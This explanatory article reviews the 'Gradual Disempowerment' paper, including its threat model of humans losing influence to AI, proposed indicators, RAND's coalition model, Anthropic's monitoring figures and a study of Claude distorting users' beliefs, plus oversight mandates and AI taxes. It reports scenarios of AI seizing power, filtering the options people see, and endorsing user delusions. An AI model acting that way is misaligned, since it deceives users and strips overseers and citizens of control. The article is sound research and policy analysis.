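# Mitigations and research agenda in the "Gradual Disempowerment" paper

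## The problem the proposals are meant to solve

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over society as artificial intelligence (AI) systems replace people in its functions. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper they posted on the preprint server arXiv in January 2025. Discussion of catastrophic risk from AI had mostly concerned deliberate misuse, or an AI system that deceives its makers and then seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how a similar outcome could come about without anyone seizing power. Companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another because a machine does it better or more cheaply, until people can no longer steer the institutions they live under.

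A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It is an eleven-page position paper, a format for arguing a view. Its abstract ends with the same call for technical research and governance work as the longer text, and its lay summary repeats the longer text's executive summary almost word for word, including the reference to "some proposals" for slowing or averting the process. Neither the abstract nor the lay summary mentions a change to those proposals. The authors' website labels the arXiv text the full version, and section 6 of that text sets out the proposals.

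By October 2026, the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). The headline also includes the claim that this scenario "may be the hardest to stop".

### How people lose their hold

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses "societal system" to mean a large structure that shapes collective outcomes, and discusses three of them, the economy, culture and states. A system's alignment is the degree to which it produces what humans want. The argument does not require present alignment to be very high. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that societal systems also produce wars and pollution, but rests the case on the overall record, in which people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

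The argument of Kulveit and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Societal systems now broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them aligned in two ways. They steer by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy (explicit alignment), and the systems also serve them because the systems cannot run without human work and thought (implicit alignment).
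3. When AI supplies the work and the thought, both kinds of alignment weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI can pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a loss of influence in one aggravates the loss in the others.
6. If the losses go far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and they may have no way back.

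The argument depends mostly on implicit alignment. "Gradual Disempowerment" says the importance of this alignment is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it.

An ordinary modern government gets its revenue largely by taxing what its people earn and spend, and it needs some of them to serve as clerks, police officers and soldiers. It therefore has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if its leaders are unkind. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a state that raised most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens' representation.

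Some governments already live on income from a resource such as oil and hardly need to tax their people. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. In a number of them, the rulers spend freely on the population but answer to it very little. This comparison supports the paper's argument only in part. Scholars dispute how much of the pattern oil itself explains, and Norway, a settled democracy before it found oil in the North Sea, remained one afterwards. So a windfall need not destroy institutions that were sound when it arrived. In another respect, the comparison understates the danger, because the rulers of oil states still need soldiers and officials and can lose their loyalty. "Gradual Disempowerment" observes that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, who therefore kept some influence, and that those regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to support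 basic human needs. A government with AI clerks and AI-run security would escape this dependence on people too.

Explicit alignment could weaken even if citizens of the AI-funded state kept the vote. A vote binds a government partly because people can strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders if it is ignored. A government that no longer needs their work can ignore the vote more easily. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways in which AI might end or permanently diminish civilisation, describes the result as formal authority that persists after effective influence has gone. It calls this condition permanent only if people have also lost, for good, every realistic means of restoring their influence, so a decade under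 an unresponsive government would not be enough by itself.

How bad the end state would be depends on whether the disempowerment is relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence but stay well off. Citizens of the AI-funded state might receive a monthly payment larger than their old wages but have no say over its size or anything else the government does. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. The payment might shrink, or AI companies might outbid households for land and electricity, and citizens would have no leverage to object. Some people might accept the relative kind, and 80,000 Hours concedes that certain versions could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems managing a happy population. But people without influence could not stop whoever provides this comfort from withdrawing it.

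"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that when people lose influence in one societal system, their influence in the others weakens too, a process called mutual reinforcement. Companies that profit from replacing people also have reason to push for laws and public attitudes that allow more of it, and every success gives them more money for the next attempt. When people use one system to correct another, the correcting system can itself become the weak point, which is called a shifted burden. For example, taxing AI companies heavily and sharing out the money uses the state to repair a loss in the economy. The tax protects people's incomes, but it also makes the state depend on AI profits, much as oil states depend on oil revenue, which lets their rulers ignore their subjects. That is no reason to drop the tax, but whoever proposes it also has to explain what would keep the government answerable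 once the money comes in.

### Why obedient AI systems would not prevent it

Much technical work on AI safety tries to make each system do what its developer or user intends. If this work succeeded completely, the finance ministry's system in the AI-funded state would collect exactly the revenue that ministers ask for, each company's system would raise that company's profits within the law, and the police force's system would follow police orders. No system would deceive anyone or seek power. The citizens would still have lost their leverage, because the ministry, the companies and the police could all operate without them.

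Users also cannot easily stop handing decisions to AI. 80,000 Hours describes how the handover might proceed, with those who refuse losing ground at each step to those who do not. The first leaders to adopt AI benefit. For example, a financial firm out-trades its rivals, and a politician with AI advisers wins an election. Their success pushes competitors to follow. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI system, and the share price falls because the system had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the software behind a public service well enough to change it. The first signs that the systems are advancing measures of success that differ from what is good for people appear only after this.

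This account is about incentives, and the same guide lists a serious objection to it. If humanity avoids the other dangers of AI, it will have very capable and loyal AI advisers, who could help it foresee this problem and solve it. Such advisers would surely help. They might honestly warn a minister in the AI-funded state that citizens were losing their hold on the government. But if a neighbouring country was automating faster, the minister would still face pressure to keep up. The minister would need an agreement that others will keep, and whether AI could help people reach and enforce such agreements is a separate, open question.

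The problem might also start before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that augmentation, AI that extends what people can do, carries a risk of its own. People tend to regard augmentation as safe, in contrast to displacement, AI that removes their influence. But people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams produce work that departs from the values human-only teams would express, they could still win by being faster or more capable. Economically and culturally important work would then drift away from human values even with people still involved in all of it. This argument is conditional and doesn't show that the drift has begun.

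### Four kinds of response and no plan

The full version of "Gradual Disempowerment" groups its proposals under four aims in Section 6. The first is to measure human influence, with metrics for the economy, culture and politics that could give early warning. The second is to limit the influence of AI, for instance through required human oversight, progressive taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms that favour human agency. The third is to strengthen human influence through sturdier democratic processes, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests in negotiation or politics. The fourth is to research "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping human values and agency in a whole system of interacting people, institutions and AI systems.

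These four aims address different parts of the argument. Limits on AI are meant to protect implicit alignment by preserving society's need for people. Better democratic tools are meant to strengthen explicit alignment, and would matter most if society stopped needing people anyway. Only ecosystem alignment directly addresses mutual reinforcement, and it is the least developed of the four because the research field hardly exists yet. Measurement changes nothing by itself, but without it, citizens of the AI-funded state could not tell whether their government still heeds them or merely continues to pay them.

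"Gradual Disempowerment" does not present its proposals as a solution. It states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment", words that the paper's website prints in bold. 80,000 Hours takes a similar position. It says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are and unsure which interventions are best, and it guesses that more research is the most useful contribution for now.

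At least one of the paper's six authors has since concluded that measures short of a halt are not enough. In a January 2026 essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026), this author calls for countries to jointly ban the building of AI systems more powerful than current ones. The author concedes that milder measures could lower the danger, "but not to an acceptable level". This judgment covers sudden takeover as well as gradual disempowerment, so it bears on more than the proposals in section 6.

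### The objection that societies fight back

The most detailed sociological criticism of the scenario appeared in August 2026, in *Why do we need social singularity?* by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička takes the account by Kulveit and colleagues, together with a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, as representative of gradual scenarios in general. He disputes the premise that AI will spread smoothly and against weak opposition. He argues that both accounts include feedback that reinforces the risk but leave out feedback that would check it, and that they treat people as onlookers.

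Jedlička proposes several mechanisms that could change the course of events. People act on what they believe a technology means, whatever its measurable effects, so fear of AI can change politics before AI itself does. Those who lose work or autonomy may organise against those whose living depends on AI, and he imagines "AI-loyalists" facing "anti-AI radicals". Early technical and legal choices are hard to undo, and the European Union, China and the United States are making different ones. Some people grow attached to AI companions, while others resent a machine that seems to limit their freedom. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which such anticipation becomes strong enough to redirect the development of AI, which could come before any technical threshold.

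Jedlička's evidence is mainly historical. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. These cases suggest that a transition without conflict is unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about who would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters did obtain contract terms on AI, but they had leverage because the studios could not yet make films without them.

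Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they answer "not necessarily". Their best reply to Jedlička may be that past resistance, through strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who would not fire on a crowd, worked because rulers needed people. In a state funded by AI, citizens could fill the streets and the revenue would still arrive. On this view, Jedlička's precedents come from societies in which implicit alignment was intact, and they cannot simply be applied to one that has lost it. His conclusion is also partly compatible with theirs, since he allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for an extended period before unrest suddenly broke out, and he notes that suppressed revolts can strengthen the existing order for decades.

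The reply is strong for the late stages and much weaker for the early ones. Organised opposition has real power while governments and companies still need people, and "Gradual Disempowerment" gives no timetable to show that such opposition would come too late. Much then depends on whether people will fight over losses that are still small while the first users of AI are visibly prospering. Jedlička's point about diverging countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent", which requires competition strong enough to overcome the resistance of every country that would prefer to keep its people necessary. If one large bloc could keep its people necessary and remain rich and secure, disempowerment elsewhere might be severe without being global, and people somewhere would still have the means to reverse it.

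## Measuring and monitoring human influence

People can resist a loss of influence early only if they notice it while it is small. Nobody can observe influence directly, so *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests indicators that should change when influence changes.

### Indicators for the economy, culture and politics

For the economy, "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. The GDP share would show how much production no longer depends on people, and so how far implicit alignment has weakened. The other two measures concern control, which can differ from AI's share of production. A company might earn most of its revenue from AI while a human board still decides where to invest, or it might leave its purchasing to an AI system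 that contributes little to GDP.

The closest thing to a current measurement comes from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. On a scale from the research group Epoch AI, "led" means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude rated how much of the work AI did. None of the work was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. Claude was rating its own role, which is a reason for some caution about the 26% figure, and an AI company is not a typical employer.

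Anthropic also reported that an automated monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and human reviewers see about 50 of those. These figures count actions rather than money, but they relate to the same concern as the paper's indicator of unsupervised spending.

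The cultural indicators are the AI-made share of widely consumed content, the extent of relationships between people and AI, and tests of how well AI persuades people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22. Of these, 33% had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have a close human friend. AI companionship is therefore common among young people, but the survey gives little sign that it has replaced human friendship so far.

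In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) proposed combining several such indicators into a Cultural Human Influence Index. The index would be a weighted average of the human share of widely consumed works, the human share of decisions about what to distribute, how much people deal with each other instead of with AI, and the diversity of AI-made culture. Because a rise in one component could hide a fall in another, Sahoo also proposed a regulatory review whenever any single component drops too fast.

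For politics, the paper suggests tracking the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security, as well as the complexity of legislation, which may show whether people can still follow their own laws. There is no political figure comparable to the 26% or the 33%. Producing one would require regularly counting, for instance, how many bills AI drafts, how often officials adopt an AI recommendation unchanged, and which security decisions no person reviews. The existing evidence tends to be anecdotal, such as the remark in *Who's in Charge?* that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. Anyone can measure the length of laws today, but laws were growing longer well before AI, so a further increase would not show whether AI was the cause. Security services' dependence on people matters a great deal to implicit alignment, but these services are among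 the least likely to publish figures.

Because changes in different systems can reinforce each other, Kulveit and colleagues also call for early warnings of this feedback. Detecting it requires tracking how a change in one system affects another. For example, researchers might check whether places where AI companies' revenue grows fastest later relax their rules on automation, and whether revenue then grows faster still. Separate economic and political indices could each show only a slow drift while the feedback between them accelerated.

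### Counting who can settle a decision

Most of these indicators measure what AI does. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published in April 2026 by the American policy research organisation RAND, instead examines who has the power to decide. Its model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power without any one of its members.

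Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many of their members are human and how many are AI

An invented example, not taken from RAND, shows why composition matters. A committee of five decides by majority, so any three members can settle a question. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. Suppose AI systems then take over the seats one at a time.

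| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, the three humans can still win a vote by themselves, and the AI systems cannot. Once AI takes a third seat, the humans can no longer win without AI support, while the three AI systems can decide anything they agree on. Every row has ten minimal coalitions of three members, so an observer who tracked only their number and size would miss this change. Nine of the ten coalitions still include a human after the third replacement, which could give false reassurance. The example assumes that the AI members might vote together. If each of them faithfully followed a different person's instructions, the humans would lose less influence than the table suggests.

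Replacing a member combines two of the three pathways that Moon and Boudreaux describe, since a human leaves the deciding group and an AI system joins it. The third is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that reach the people who decide. A committee of five humans would look perfect in the table even if an AI system had already discarded every proposal it ranked low. Boudreaux calls this pathway the subtlest in a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), because people would not know about the options they never saw. An evaluation would therefore need to examine the discarded proposals as well as the votes.

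The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This condition alone measures how concentrated power is, not who holds it. A human dictator would meet it, but the committee with five AI members would not, because it still has ten minimal coalitions. Here too, the coalition's composition is needed to distinguish a human tyranny from the situation that worries Boudreaux, in which AI systems are in control. He says people might not recover from that situation because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly.

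A researcher can list every coalition in a committee of five but not in a national economy. For larger settings, RAND suggests tracking trends that are easier to observe, such as how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI system handles. In June 2026 Boudreaux and his colleagues were developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people who still know how to do the work.

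### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

The largest direct study so far, *Who's in Charge?*, concerns individuals. Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors, two of whom had also worked on "Gradual Disempowerment", analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgements, or act in ways that did not reflect their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the team mostly rated the potential for such distortion rather than actual harm.

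A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest on four levels from none to severe. For example, a conversation in which Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot might be graded as severe for potentially distorted belief. Human raters checked a sample, and more than 95% of the model's grades came within one level of theirs. That level of agreement is easier to reach on a scale with only four levels, and the team warns against treating the rates as precise.

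Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of belief, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development.

The trend over time is harder to interpret. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the team used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that year, rising sharply around June 2025. This may be partly because users brought more personal problems to Claude, but the rate also rose within the riskier subjects. The kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed,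 and *Who's in Charge?* does not identify a cause.

Users gave more approval than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Approval fell below average when users had acted on Claude's words and come to regret it, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. This suggests that many of them had not noticed the belief was false. Training an assistant to earn such ratings could therefore encourage behaviour that users would not want on reflection.

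This evidence does not show whether people are losing influence over society. Each transcript is viewed in isolation, all of them come from one company's product, and a chat does not show who sets wages or writes laws. A clerk who lost a job to AI might get accurate and respectful help from Claude with every job application and still have lost the leverage that the job provided. The study acknowledges that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much distortion of individual judgement. It is better evidence about the risk that people who use AI to augment their work will keep their roles but stop exercising their own judgement in them.

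### Why adoption figures are not enough

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that many proposed metrics do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they might just be getting more done. The objection applies to the 26% at Anthropic and to most of the indicators in "Gradual Disempowerment", because augmentation and displacement can both raise them.

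Some existing data help to draw this distinction. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index classed just over half of conversations on Claude's consumer site as augmentation, meaning that the user learned something, refined a piece of work or asked for feedback. Most use was automation where companies had built Claude into their own software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 programming sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. This suggests that a programmer can hand over nearly all the typing and still direct the work. But the same split could hide a loss of influence if people increasingly chose among plans that Claude had suggested.

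The LessWrong post suggests combining adoption figures with interviews, people's own reports of whether they feel disempowered, and checks on whether they can still predict how a system will behave. It also proposes a direct test for rubber-stamping, which is approving AI decisions without properly examining them. The tester sends a human overseer cases that ought to raise an objection and records how many get through. For instance, a bank could plant loan files with obvious errors among those its AI system recommends for approval. One reply points out that this would mainly catch the failures testers expect. An overseer may spot the error and still do nothing, for fear of liability or because the institution responds too slowly.

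*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) finds faults in the best-known mathematical measures of power. One measure, called POWER, is the value that an agent could expect to obtain by acting as well as possible, averaged over many goals it might have. Someone who received large rewards regardless of their actions would score highly without having any influence over what happens. Another measure, called empowerment, is the largest amount of information that a person's choice of action can carry about what happens next. A person with four buttons that reliably produce four different results has two bits of empowerment, and a person whose four buttons all do the same thing has none. Empowerment does capture influence over what happens, but it ignores what the person wants, so a fall from two bits to one does not show how much that person has lost by their own standards. It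 also ignores whether the person knows what the buttons do. The LessWrong post makes a similar point with a remote control for the universe whose buttons nobody has explained.

### Whether people would notice anyway

New indices of human influence might not be worth much effort if people would see disempowerment coming and stop it. Raymond Douglas (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, lists a version of this argument among the main replies to the paper he co-wrote. The argument is that humanity will have good reason to solve the problem in any case, so people who worry about AI should work on other dangers. The prospect of capable AI advisers makes this argument stronger.

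People would surely notice some losses, such as mass unemployment, but others may not feel like losses. Boudreaux told RAND that handing decisions to AI could feel like a convenience or a relief. Sahoo argues that cultural disempowerment is hidden from the people it affects, because culture forms the preferences by which they would judge the change. This is hard to test, since contentment would look much the same in a captured culture and a healthy one, but users' approval in *Who's in Charge?* is at least consistent with it. Public opinion is also inconclusive. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in Western ones.

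Noticing the problem is also not enough if competition puts anyone who acts alone at too great a disadvantage. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud predicts that voters will keep electing politicians who promise to protect jobs and human oversight, but that these politicians will have no workable way to slow automation. In this forecast, the public sees the problem clearly and still fails to stop it. The forecast may underrate what voters can do while the economy still needs them.

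The objection does little to weaken the case for measurement, even if it is right about how things will turn out. People who notice a loss of influence need evidence to convince others, and countries that agree to limit automation need a way to check that the others are complying. If humanity solves the problem in time, good indicators will probably have helped.

### What researchers still need to find out

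For research on measurement, Kulveit and colleagues ask how to tell helpful augmentation from harmful displacement, at what tipping points human influence becomes critically weakened, and how to measure whether an intervention works. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats all three questions as research priorities. It adds that even for military systems alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

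Tests for rubber-stamping and studies of who makes which decisions help answer the first question, though neither shows whether a whole society is keeping its influence. The five-seat committee's tipping point can be calculated exactly only because its voting rule is known. For most of society, researchers would first have to work out the rule. A model described by MIT shows how a threshold might arise without any vote. In the model, accurate AI answers give people less reason to learn for themselves, and that learning maintains the general knowledge everyone shares. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but with very accurate AI the harm to shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. A community also needs to keep its stock of knowledge above a critical level. The model shows that such a threshold is possible but does not locate one in a real country.

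To judge an intervention, researchers need data from before it began and a comparison group. If one country required human review of AI decisions and its neighbour did not, researchers could compare how often people in each country overrode the AI. Competition between the two countries would make the result harder to interpret, because companies might move their automated work across the border.

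Douglas also asks which features of the world to track as indicators, how to forecast their values, and how to assemble a representative set that allows for what is important but hard to measure. He notes that indicators must make sense to governments, some of which may develop their own reasons to reduce human influence. He also asks how to act on an indicator without making it unreliable. According to Goodhart's law, once people have a reason to improve a number, it stops being a good guide to what it once measured. For example, if regulators rewarded companies for overriding AI more often, managers could reject a few trivial recommendations each week and accept all the important ones.

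By August 2025, Duvenaud had pointed to a Gradual Disempowerment Index, meant to track how much agency people are losing, among the emerging projects he mentioned in his interview with Wiblin. The interview describes this research as at a "beta" stage. A small public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, has a similar purpose and collects indicators and news. In April 2026 Moon and Boudreaux wrote that there were still no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making.

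## Limiting the influence of AI systems

The most direct mitigation in "Gradual Disempowerment" is to restrict what AI systems may decide, own and earn. Kulveit and colleagues suggest human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in particular domains, limits on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets, progressive taxes on AI revenue, and cultural norms against unaccountable AI. The paper describes each proposal in a line or two without a detailed design, so existing laws and bills are the best guide to how such limits might work.

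### Requiring a human decision

An oversight mandate keeps an institution dependent on people. If a bank needs a loan officer's approval to refuse a loan, it must keep employing loan officers, and any of them can object. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit. Developers must build these systems so that a person can override or stop them, and the organisations that use them must assign someone competent to do so. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

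In other cases the regulator plans to reduce oversight over time. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so the pilot also limits the domain of AI autonomy.

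This is probably sensible medicine. If 500 patients come to no harm, a doctor who rereads every acne cream prescription is wasting time that sicker patients need. But after the hundredth patient, the doctor can no longer stop a prescription before the patient gets it. A good safety record justifies each reduction in review, and nobody has to ask at any stage whether the doctor's role is worth keeping for another reason, such as the leverage it gives people. Many separate, reasonable decisions like this could add up to the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

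A mandate for human oversight can also remain in force after it has stopped working. An overseer who cannot follow the AI system's reasoning, and who knows that every objection slows the firm down, has good reason to approve its decisions. Tests for rubber-stamping could expose this, but legally requiring someone to be present does not give them the knowledge or courage to disagree.

### Property, personhood and norms

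An AI system that held its own money could hire, buy and lobby without any person's consent, and "Gradual Disempowerment" mentions that some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves. Several American states have considered laws against this. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced by Representative Claggett in 2025, would deny AI systems legal personhood. Under the bill, an AI system could not own property, hold a leadership position in a business or bear liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill went to a House committee, and the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page records no vote on it. Fox News describes a similar bill in Missouri and a 2022 Idaho bill that reserves legal personhood for human beings.

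Claggett's main concern is blame, and he wants courts to be able to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", as News From The States reported. That would help with accountability, because a director who is liable for an AI system's purchases has a reason to check them before signing. It would do much less to limit influence, because a company can own property and its human director can legally follow the AI system's advice on every purchase. Most of the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe happens through companies and governments that people still formally control.

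The Ohio bill would also forbid AI systems from marrying, which would turn a cultural norm into law. Norms can influence behavior that regulators can't. Customers might avoid a company that lets software fire its staff, and professionals might look down on a colleague who signs whatever the AI system drafts. Such pressure works only if people can see who made the decision and the company still needs their business or respect. People can also weaken norms. Kulveit and colleagues point out that some are already trying, out of self-interest, to reduce the stigma around romantic relationships with AI.

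### Taxing AI revenue

Kulveit and colleagues want progressive taxes to redistribute money to people and subsidise human participation in key sectors. A bill in the US House of Representatives would attempt both. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), major AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever was greater. Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less and would increase as it rose above that level. The money would fund jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

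Governments may need a new source of revenue in any case. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise, as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, a wage tax can raise at most about 46% of output when capital earns 40% of all income, and less than 10% when capital earns 90%. By comparison, the United States now collects about 25% of its output in taxes of all kinds. The maximum approaches zero as AI takes over the remaining work.

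Governments could tax many other things instead. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation, and includes limiting power as one purpose of taxation. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing what people consume, including tokens sold to final users, while people still do most of the consuming. They would mostly leave taxes on computing hardware until later, because such taxes discourage investment.

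This advice is about raising money efficiently, and it conflicts with the aim of limiting AI. An efficient token tax exempts business use, and *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) adopts the same exemption. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI agents would therefore pay no token tax on the agents' work, but a tax meant to slow displacement would have to fall on that insurer. Korinek and Lockwood do discuss the argument that such taxes can steer companies towards inventing tools that make workers more productive. This steering stops working once human labour has lost most of its value.

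The subsidies have a similar weakness. Korinek and Lockwood report that paying people to work is better than paying them unconditionally only if the work has benefits that workers do not take into account, such as greater political stability. Citizens' collective leverage is arguably such a benefit, since hardly anyone takes a job to preserve it. But a job gives people leverage only if others need the work done. Parents would immediately notice a strike by childcare workers, but a government could ignore a long strike by people it paid to check forms that nobody needed.

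### What the tax would do to the state

An AI tax would also shift the burden from the economy to the state, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. It would give the state new power over its citizens, because people who could once have withheld their taxes would then receive a payment that the state could take away.

A second model by Korinek and Lockwood shows how people could be relatively disempowered yet have excellent living standards. An AI entity owns all the capital in the economy, and the government taxes that capital to support people. Under simple assumptions, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year, however productive the AI is. Suppose that AI capital worth 100 grows to 120 in a year, after the entity's own spending. The tax takes 4.8 and leaves 115.2. If growth continues at the same pace, the next year's tax raises about 5.5, so people's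 income rises by roughly 15% a year while they own none of the capital. The model assumes that the government can collect the tax and will pass all of it on, but a population without leverage could not count on either.

Irwin and colleagues conclude that governments should pass such taxes early, before they lose their reason to look after citizens. They overstate their evidence from oil states, since they say most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, though both countries are fairly rich. Passing the taxes early would help, but a later government could repeal them if nobody had the power to object.

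Giving people shares might leave them less dependent on the state than giving them payments. Korinek and Lockwood discuss "Universal Basic Capital", under which individuals would own stakes in AI companies. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans part of those companies through shares. Shareholders would not depend on each year's budget, but they would still rely on the state to enforce their ownership.

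### Why the authors call these limits stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps", partly because the limits sacrifice value. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more a company gains by getting around it.

A company that cares only about money obeys a rule if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine is at least what it would save by disobeying. If the chance of detection is 20% and letting AI decide alone saves the company 10, the fine must be at least 50. If better AI raises the saving to 100, the fine must be at least 500. However, the AI Act caps fines for breaking its high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A large company facing a 20% chance of the maximum fine would lose 0.6% of turnover on average, so it would profit from breaking the rules whenever doing so saved more than that.

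Companies also care about their reputation and their licences, and some managers obey the law because it is the law. Compliance is therefore better than the financial calculation alone would predict. But the saving will probably grow as AI improves, and nothing makes these other motives grow with it.

Regulators could try to make detection more likely. For token taxes, Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers, which run the models on their computers, check the token counts that AI companies report. If the counts proved unreliable, the tax authority would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect how the model generates its output. The first two steps still depend on unsolved technical problems. A company could also avoid the cloud by running an open model on its own machines, so Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international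 register of advanced chips. These measures would not catch a company that kept a human reviewer but expected the reviewer to approve everything.

Douglas considers red tape "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". Both judgements are plausible, because an ordinary fine is enough to deter rule-breaking early on, when it saves little, but not once the savings grow large. Limits therefore work best before most people see a need for them, and they can give people time to develop more durable arrangements.

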